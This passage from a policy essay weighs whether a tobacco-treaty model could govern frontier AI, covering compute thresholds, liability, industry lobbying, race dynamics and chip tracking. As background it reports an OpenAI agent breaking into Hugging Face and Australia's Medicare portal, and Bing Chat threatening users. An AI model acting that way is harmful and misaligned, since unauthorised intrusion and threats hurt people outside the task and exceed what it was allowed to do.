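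The treaty could oblige every Party to register training runs above a set amount of computation, require independent tests of the resulting models, and make developers protect those models from theft. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the Parties would have to revise the threshold often. The Montreal Protocol has a suitable procedure. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the vote binds all of them, whereas an amendment to the tobacco treaty binds only the Parties that accept it.

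These duties should apply before a company releases a model. According to Görgen, OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing. A treaty that regulated only models on sale would not cover testing, and would let a company do its riskiest work in a lenient country and then bring the finished model home.

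The tobacco treaty makes each Party responsible for advertising that leaves its territory, and an AI treaty could do the same for models and agents. A country would have to take reasonable steps to stop companies from using its territory to run systems that harm people elsewhere. If the United States had accepted such a duty, and OpenAI ran its agent from there, Australia could have raised the Medicare intrusion as a treaty matter between governments. As with advertising, the duty could apply even if the victim's country had not joined the treaty.

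Protocols would contain the technical detail. Villalobos and Maas suggest one on AI safety and model evaluation. Another could track advanced chips, as the illicit trade protocol tries to do for cigarettes, by giving each chip a unique identifier and recording who buys it and where it goes. Governments could then see when someone was assembling a large data centre in a country with no rules. Tracking should work better for chips than for cigarettes, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and each one costs thousands of dollars. The EU's auditors found that tracking codes don't help against illegal cigarette factories, but a criminal group can't make advanced chips in a temporary warehouse factory.

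Poorer states would need help that the tobacco treaty never guaranteed. A country with cheap electricity may attract a data centre long before it has anyone who can evaluate the AI systems running in it. If richer members paid for an international team of evaluators, such a country could apply the common minimum without building its own institute. The UN has begun to set up channels for such help. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' expertise in July 2026. The tobacco treaty has never required its Parties to pay one another any particular sum, which suggests that an AI treaty should fix the size of contributions in its text.

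Villalobos and Maas also suggest offering AI's benefits in return for compliance, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up weapons. This could attract states that have no frontier developer and little to gain from regulating one. The offer would be expensive, though, because private companies own the best models, and governments would have to buy access for other members or compel the companies to provide it.

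A treaty might also help a small state in legal disputes. If a data-centre company brought an investment claim against new safety rules, the government could rely on evidence already accepted by the treaty's members, as Uruguay did against Philip Morris.

Liability could reduce the gain from relocating more directly than any rule about where training takes place. The tobacco treaty asks Parties only to "consider" legislation on liability. An AI treaty could require each Party to let foreign victims sue in its courts and to enforce judgments against companies with assets there. A developer that trained its model in a lenient country would then still have to pay for the harm it caused in a strict one. Under present law, victims have to rely on whatever existing statutes apply. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a legal advocacy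 group has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face intrusion, relying partly on the state's law against computer fraud.

Negotiators would be tempted to postpone rules on liability. The Basel Convention did, and the liability protocol its members adopted in 1999 still lacked enough ratifications to take effect 25 years later. The worst AI accidents could also cost more than any company owns, which makes liability more limited for AI than for tobacco. Compulsory insurance would help cover large losses but not catastrophic ones.

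Reporting would have to be much faster than under the tobacco treaty, whose Parties file their first report within two years of joining. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August 2026 and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. An AI treaty could require companies to report serious incidents to their own government within days, and require that government to warn any other country affected. Parties would also report large training runs on their territory, which would supply evidence of a kind that researchers lack for tobacco. If a country passed a law and registered runs then fell there and rose in its neighbours, other governments could see the shift within months. Someone would have to check these figures, because self-reports made tobacco laws look stronger than they were. Verification is one of the hardest problems for any AI treaty.

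A frontier AI treaty would also need a counterpart to Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty to stop AI companies from writing their own rules, although excluding the companies could deprive governments of expertise they need.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Only one of the main international instruments creates legal duties.

| Instrument | Who has agreed | Legally binding? | Does it address relocation? |
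|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Yes | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | Only indirectly, by asking for common standards |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Six American companies | No | Not in the points made public |
| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | Nobody yet | No | Not among its announced subjects |

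The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the ten that signed that day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It applies to AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the tobacco treaty, it requires a first report within two years.

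The convention's exemptions leave out much of what a treaty on relocation would need to cover. The convention doesn't apply to national defence, and Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which excludes most training of frontier models. For private companies, each Party can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". A developer could therefore face different rules in two countries that both comply.

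*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations published by the Berlin think tank GPPi, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken the convention. But it finds that such compromises also made the convention easier for countries around the world to accept. China took no part in the talks. Countries outside Europe can join, but those that did not help draft the convention can be invited only if its existing Parties agree unanimously. Villalobos and Maas want a separate treaty open to all states. They think many states may stay out of this one even without the invitation requirement, because those states had little part in the negotiations.

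*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) addresses frontier AI more directly but has no legal force. Leaders published the statement on 21 September 2026, as governments gathered for the UN General Assembly. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

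An institution with those powers could help prevent relocation, but agreeing to explore one does not commit any country to building it. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside European governments, so interest in common rules extends beyond rich Western countries. The original list included neither the United States nor China. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day.

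Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies made a further pledge in Paris on 9 November. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These voluntary commitments match two of the duties that a common minimum would contain.

The White House announced its own agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Duball, it calls for companies to monitor what their models can do, give staff the authority to prevent intrusions, and hire outside auditors who report to a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors'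 reports.

A promise of this kind may have one advantage over a national law, because a company can keep it wherever it trains its models. But some companies, including every Chinese developer, have not signed the agreement, and it sets no penalty for signatories that break their word. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. The agreement also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. There is reason to doubt that this will happen soon, because Sanders-Jackson and colleagues concluded that voluntary cigarette warnings slowed the adoption of compulsory ones.

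Britain's Manchester Compact is the newest proposal. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek it during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments still have to negotiate the terms and decide whether they will be binding. The G20 includes the United States and China, so even a modest agreement on disclosure among its members would cover the home countries of most frontier developers. Neither the Council of Europe's convention nor the September call has done that.

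## Whether AI companies should be kept out of AI rule-making

An AI company that dislikes a proposed safety rule can lobby against it and encourage other governments to offer looser rules. To counter this kind of pressure, the guidelines on Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it. An equally strict rule for frontier AI would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from helping draft laws about their own models. Some researchers think AI companies behave enough like tobacco companies to justify this. But few governments can test a frontier model without its developer's help, whereas a government laboratory can test cigarettes independently.

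### Who pays for AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how the two industries fund universities. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a research fund and ran a full-page "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. By 1986 the fund boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive, and they funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The motives behind the fund became public only through litigation in the 1990s.

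To see how far technology companies' money reaches, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the online CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Faculty | Total | Funding known | Funded directly by a large technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 267 | 149 | 77 (52% of those known) |
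| Those working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 (58%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 (58%) |

If doctoral funding, internships and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories (97%) had an industry tie. But an internship from ten years ago is a weak tie, and another 16 ethics authors had published too little about themselves to classify. Ethics authors were also no more likely than other AI researchers to have direct funding, which suggests that companies were funding AI research in general rather than trying to win over their critics.

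The study by Abdalla and Abdalla, one of whom had interned at Google, shows that conflicts of interest are common at four elite universities. It didn't test whether funded researchers reached conclusions more favorable to their funders. The two researchers also say they can't prove intent without internal documents like those that came out in the tobacco lawsuits.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains that politicians who oppose AI rules often say they want more evidence first, but the companies the rules would cover produce much of that evidence and can withhold the rest. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never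 published a report on what went wrong.

Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of them had company ties that the article didn't disclose, and one was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The researchers later added a note that some of them had other affiliations, but didn't name the companies. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. It also called for incident reporting and outside testing, which a company trying to hide its risks would probably not want.

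### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The paper examines the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry's influence leads officials to put its interests before the public's. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most interviewees were more worried about weak rules than about strict ones designed to keep out competitors. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy.

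*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the leading developers' submissions to the US government. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to rapid deployment and for more energy, and used the threat of relocation as a lobbying argument, warning that foreign governments were already "actively courting American AI companies". But Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system.

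Some of the money goes into elections. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the money was meant to promote industry-friendly policies and a favourable view of AI.

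Birhane and colleagues also searched 100 news articles for 27 tactics and found 249 instances. The count is a poor guide to how common each tactic is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. When two people coded each article separately, they agreed completely on 21 and had no tactic in common on 35, though they later settled their differences. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics, which include moving to countries with weaker rules and threatening a government with economic loss.

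AI companies can also withhold a product from a country whose rules they dislike, and a government whose hospitals and tax offices rely on one company's model might give way. Tobacco companies lack this leverage because health ministers would not mind if cigarette sales stopped.

Companies appear less dominant in written consultations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US agencies about AI. They found no reliable difference in how much businesses and others cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. By contrast, an earlier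 study they cite found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest or without peer review.

This is somewhat reassuring about public comments, but a company with access to ministers has less need to cite sources. Tran and colleagues point out that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings, none of which their data covers.

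### What governments would lose

AI companies share more interests with the public than cigarette makers do. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves accept that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm. A developer whose model gives dangerous medical advice will lose customers, so it wants some of the same things as a regulator.

AI companies and the public have less of a shared interest when the people harmed aren't customers. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, the patients had no contract with OpenAI to cancel. An international treaty would mainly address harm to people who aren't customers, so the interests of companies and the public conflict more over a treaty than over most AI policy.

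The practical objection to keeping companies out is that they have the models, the training data and most of the people who understand them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this as a danger too, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to these companies, which have their own interests. But the findings of Tran and colleagues suggest that outsiders can supply the published science. Developers are needed only for private information, such as the results of their internal tests, and a regulator can demand that by law.

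Casper and colleagues list 15 duties that would make companies disclose such information without giving them a say over the rules. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and pay for independent risk assessments. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments. A regulator still needs staff who know what to ask for and can understand the answers. Many countries don't have such staff, so a ban on informal contact with developers could leave them writing rules without the information they need.

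Excluding AI companies would also leave rule-making open to other groups with a stake in the outcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could also sway a regulator. A hospital association that opposes an AI diagnostic tool may be trying to protect patients or its members' fees.

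Article 5.3 also works best when a government and an industry want different things. Birhane and colleagues found officials in the United States, Britain and the EU repeating the industry's arguments about competitiveness and red tape. A minister who sees a national AI company as a source of growth may weaken a safety rule even if no one lobbies for it. Tobacco control has the same problem in Japan, where the finance ministry earns dividends from Japan Tobacco.

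### When AI companies ask for rules

At a private lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on heads of government to form an American-led coalition to set AI standards. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on chips and access to frontier models, and to exclude China. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies alone should not decide the technology's future, and proposed an international forum to agree on testing standards and provide impartial analysis of the risks.

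PYMNTS was sceptical about the timing. A few days earlier, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models, and Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to want agreed terms of access, which could reassure foreign customers. PYMNTS described the coalition as "a kind of NATO for AI", concerned more with national security than with safety. The coalition would also leave Chinese developers outside the common rules, so it would do little to stop risky work from moving to China or continuing there.

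Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 gave several explanations for AI companies' calls for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large developers wanted the law to require what they already did, so that complying would cost them little and their competitors would have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private. During talks on the EU's AI Act, for instance, companies tried to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would qualify.

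The common suspicion that developers want strict rules to shut out smaller rivals is less convincing. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that large technology firms have tended to exploit existing rules and seldom sought new ones.

Companies can exploit public suspicion of industry influence. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can oppose a law by complaining that big companies have captured the regulator. The complaint appeals most to people who already distrust big companies. A government can infer little about motives from a call for rules or an accusation of capture. It would learn more from the changes a company requests to a specific clause, and the public can judge those requests only if someone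 publishes them.

### Partial versions of Article 5.3

Governments could adopt some of the tobacco guidelines' measures, such as publishing records of their contacts with industry, and still consult developers. Experience with tobacco gives good evidence that such records expose influence, but weaker evidence that they prevent it. Researchers couldn't establish who persuaded New Zealand's government to repeal its tobacco law because they had no such records. In Slovenia, documents revealed which lobbyists were behind the delay to plain packaging, but the delay still went through. Most of the AI experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that transparency would be enough.

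Meeting records are still cheap to keep, and they are informative. Because senior members of the European Commission register their meetings, we know that 77% of their registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. By contrast, we know about the G7 lunch from unnamed sources and OpenAI's own briefing. A useful rule would cover meetings with ministers, legislators and treaty delegations as well as civil servants. A treaty should apply the rule in every member country, or companies could lobby where nobody keeps a record.

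The tobacco record shows that declarations of interest are necessary but not sufficient. Cigarette makers announced their research fund in the newspapers, and it still steered scientists away from studying the dangers of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla quote the argument that separating professionals from industry matters more than disclosure. Officials who declare shares in a company should sell them or leave the decision to someone else. Birhane and colleagues found four reported cases, two in the United States and two in Britain, of people holding stakes in companies while in public office.

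There is less evidence for limits on moving between government and industry. The case of the New Zealand minister who had once worked for Philip Morris shows why the tobacco guidelines recommend such limits, but it doesn't show that they work. A similar case in AI is that of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, then lobbied to exempt it from parts of the EU's AI Act.

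A total ban on moves between government and industry would do more harm in AI than in tobacco. A health ministry can regulate cigarettes without hiring anyone from a cigarette company, but a government that wants to evaluate frontier models needs people who have built them. A better rule would let officials take jobs in industry but bar them from lobbying their former colleagues for a few years, and would require recruits from industry to sell their shares.

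The history of tobacco is strongest as an argument for funding research independently. Besides the record of the industry's research fund, Abdalla and Abdalla cite studies which found that tobacco-sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke were skewed and of lower quality than other symposia. They suggest that technology companies could pay into national funding bodies instead of choosing which academics to support. Money alone wouldn't make AI research independent, though, because scientists often need a developer's permission to study a frontier model in depth, as well as a great deal of computing power. Governments would have to provide the computing power and give researchers a legal right of access to the models.

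The last option is to let companies give technical advice without a vote. The tobacco evidence on this is mixed. Customs officers in the EU valued manufacturers' help with counterfeits, but auditors feared it could skew enforcement. Denying companies a vote also offers little protection by itself, because the Slovenian lobbyists had no vote and still gained influence by writing part of the bill.

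The same could happen with technical standards for AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, warn that rules based on computing power give more influence to the few companies that own it, and that industry-funded safety tests can let developers grade themselves. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the most important stage came before anyone drafted a law, when companies could still influence how officials saw the problem.

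Officials should therefore decide what they want to regulate and write the first draft themselves, with help from scientists who have no stake in the outcome. They can then send developers specific written questions and publish the answers, but they don't have to agree with them. In a study of 854 US federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

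## Whether such a treaty could stop AI risk from relocating

Even a strict AI treaty that companies hadn't weakened could fail if the most dangerous work continued in a country that hadn't joined. The tobacco treaty can do a lot of good even though 13 UN member states are outside it. An AI treaty with similar gaps might not, because some of the harm it would have to prevent is different in kind from the harm tobacco does.

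### One country outside the treaty

Suppose ten equal countries each smoke 100 units of cigarettes a year, and nine of them join a treaty that halves their smoking. That prevents 450 units. At 30% leakage, companies make up 135 of those units by selling more in the tenth country. Total smoking still falls from 1,000 units to 685. Smoking in the tenth country more than doubles, from 100 units to 235, but people in the other nine still get the full benefit of their own laws.

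Suppose each of the ten countries has one AI project with a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some fixed period. If the projects are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If nine countries then join a treaty that makes their projects completely safe, the project left outside still carries a 5% risk, or 10% if relocation doubles it.

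| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent projects at 5% each, no treaty | 40% |
| Nine made safe, the outsider stays at 5% | 5% |
| Nine made safe, the outsider rises to 10% | 10% |
| Nine halve their risk to 2.5%, the outsider rises to 10% | 28% |
| All ten share one flaw and fail together or not at all, no treaty | 5% |
| Same shared flaw, nine made safe, the outsider rises to 10% | 10% |

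On these figures, an AI treaty would still be useful with a single outsider. Going from 40% to 10% removes three-quarters of the risk, while the tobacco treaty in the example removes less than a third of the smoking. Unlike with tobacco, though, every treaty member still faces the whole remaining 10%, and no law it passes at home can reduce that. Governments also couldn't learn from a catastrophe and try a better policy afterwards, as they did with smoking.

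The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The comparison favors the AI treaty by assuming that it eliminates the risk among its members, while the tobacco treaty only halves the harm. If AI members only halve their risk too, the total risk is still 28%. It is also doubtful that the projects' risks are independent, because developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. If all ten projects had the same hidden flaw, stopping nine would not reduce the risk, and doubling the outsider's risk would increase it.

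The total risk also depends on the length of the period. If the outsider's 10% risk recurs every year, it alone reaches 41% within five years. In that case the treaty only delays the danger by a few years, and the delay is useful only if someone uses it to make AI safer or to bring the outsider into the treaty.

The 5% is only an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. If ten independent projects produced a combined risk of 10%, each would carry about 1%. One project outside the treaty would then leave a risk of about 1%, or 2% if relocation doubled it. The argument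 is the same with these smaller numbers, but a government could more easily decide that the risk is worth taking.

Most of the harm AI does today is more like the harm from smoking, because it falls on particular people and adds up case by case. Examples include a hiring program that rejects good applicants and a faked voice that persuades someone to transfer money. The World Internet Conference paper counts about 400 recorded AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024, though better reporting may explain some of the rise. If nine countries halve such incidents, their people benefit even when some of the activity moves to a tenth country. Unlike cigarette smoke, the activity that moves can still harm them, since a fraudster in the tenth country can telephone victims in the other nine. A treaty that only some countries join works best against these everyday harms, but countries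 need it least there because they can deal with many of them through their own laws.

### Governments that want frontier AI

Governments could join the tobacco treaty without giving a rival any advantage. Some, such as Japan's and China's, had money at stake, but none thought that reducing smoking at home would make it more likely to lose a war. Frontier AI is different because governments want it for their armed forces as well as their economies.

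The United States openly promotes its AI technology. A recent executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", has federal agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security calls the country the global leader in the technology and promises to promote its adoption abroad (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Both American and Chinese lawmakers have also backed away from proposals for stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind each other, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

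In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates it as harder to control on most of them. Chemical weapons were often less useful than conventional ones, and using them carried a stigma. AI has both military and commercial value, brings prestige and has no substitute. These ratings are one person's judgement, but the main contrast is hard to dispute, because a country could give up nerve gas without giving up economic growth.

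Whether a treaty could overcome these motives depends on what kind of race this is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The treaty would then need penalties, because promises alone wouldn't stop states from racing. In a trust problem, each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, so good verification might be enough. Dasdan thinks AI development plausibly fits the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't claim to have proved it, and cites other researchers who see a trust problem.

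A state that is ahead has the least reason to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. Suppose the leader assigns a value of 1 to a safe, shared outcome and 0 to either losing the race or a catastrophe. If it has an 80% chance of winning and the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) times the value of victory. The leader should join unless it values victory more than about 1.6 times as much as the shared outcome. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at only 1%, that threshold drops to about 1.3.

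In this simple model, persuading the leader that AI is dangerous matters less than how much it values winning. But the model treats extinction as no worse than coming second, and a government that considered extinction worse would have a much stronger reason to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model and finds that joining can benefit even a state with an 80% chance of winning. It adds that the state behind could offer concessions to make the deal more attractive.

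### Ten years from first call to force

The tobacco treaty took ten years from the World Health Assembly's first request in 1995 to its entry into force in 2005, and Parties then had another five years to ban advertising. On the same timetable, an AI treaty that governments first called for today would bind its members in late 2036. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI taking over AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. A frontier developer can also relocate quickly. According to Finke, a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months, and the fastest plan for a much larger, one-gigawatt centre is 12 months.

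However, much of the decade that the tobacco treaty took passed before negotiations began. Formal talks ran from October 2000 to May 2003, less than three years, even though they involved most of the world's governments. A frightening event can speed up negotiations further. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated unusually quickly. The two countries and Britain signed a treaty against most nuclear tests the following August. They had already been discussing a test ban for years, so the crisis mainly gave them a reason to finish. This suggests drafting an AI treaty and testing inspection methods before a crisis, even though few leaders are interested then.

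Speed also affects how much notice a state should have to give before leaving. A Party to the tobacco treaty must give a year's notice, and since cigarettes don't become more dangerous in a year, the other Parties lose nothing by waiting. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly began building a large data centre. That is shorter than the notice period in almost three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. A short notice period may persuade nervous governments to join, but it also means no member can rely on the others for more than four months at a time.

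### Counting cigarettes and finding chips

A tax office can count cigarettes when a manufacturer sells them, and although smugglers avoid the count, a seized pack is easy to recognise. A training run instead produces a file, which the developer can copy or hide. Outsiders can't count this product the same way, so they have to infer what happened from chips, electricity and buildings, or inspect the site.

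Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that the computing a country declares was really used as claimed, and that the country has no undeclared computing. They describe six largely separate ways of doing this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
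- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

States could start on the last three soon, since these need little new technology. People will probably be able to get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view, but argue that physical inspections can often replace tools that don't exist yet. That is technically reasonable, but motive becomes the problem again, because a government that treats its data centres as military assets won't want foreign inspectors in them.

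Undeclared computing is harder to monitor than declared computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one can calculate how long a hidden facility would need to break a treaty limit.

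| Chips in one facility | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. A building with 1,000 chips could break that limit in a month, and it might be indistinguishable from a warehouse in satellite images, so their draft bans any group of more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to look for something a medium-sized company could buy and keep in a back room. Small hidden sites matter much less at the higher threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵. But as training methods improve, even a treaty that starts with a high limit may have to lower it.

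Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for them afterwards. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip and halt production if tracking failed. Tobacco production has no such bottleneck, as the illegal cigarette factories in the EU show.

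Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It looked for large sites using public information, so governments should do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. 20,000 chips, or 0.1% of the total, would be enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

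### Chinese companies and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries and using them over the internet. The Korean journalist 황 (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, recounts a *Financial Times* report of November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. Malaysia had attracted such centres with cheap land and electricity. The companies didn't have to move their offices or engineers, or break the law. An AI developer can move its training abroad with only a contract and a good internet connection, whereas a cigarette maker needs shops and customers in a new market.

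Washington took some time to react. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that officials were still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026, after a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the gap. The government then filed a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. A treaty can't take effect that quickly, though the drawback of such speed was that the public could comment only afterwards.

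The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to chips in any data centre in the world that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Anyone who sends advanced chips to such a centre now needs an American licence, and so does a centre that takes on such customers later. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of processing performance. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which would take over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

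The rule covers several possible workarounds. A Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the rule applies according to where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. It also can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites that operate as one, because the limit covers "linked data centers" together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

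Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that some Chinese AI companies had asked overseas data centres about reserving capacity before the rule took effect. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The tobacco treaty gives governments five years to ban advertising, which would be far too long in this market.

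Early reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers but not stop them. People familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, according to the same story, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These forecasts come from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect, and Z.AI was already late because OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train a new model on their models' answers, which is called distillation. Companies can also respond to a chip shortage by building models that need fewer chips. Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times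 its size.

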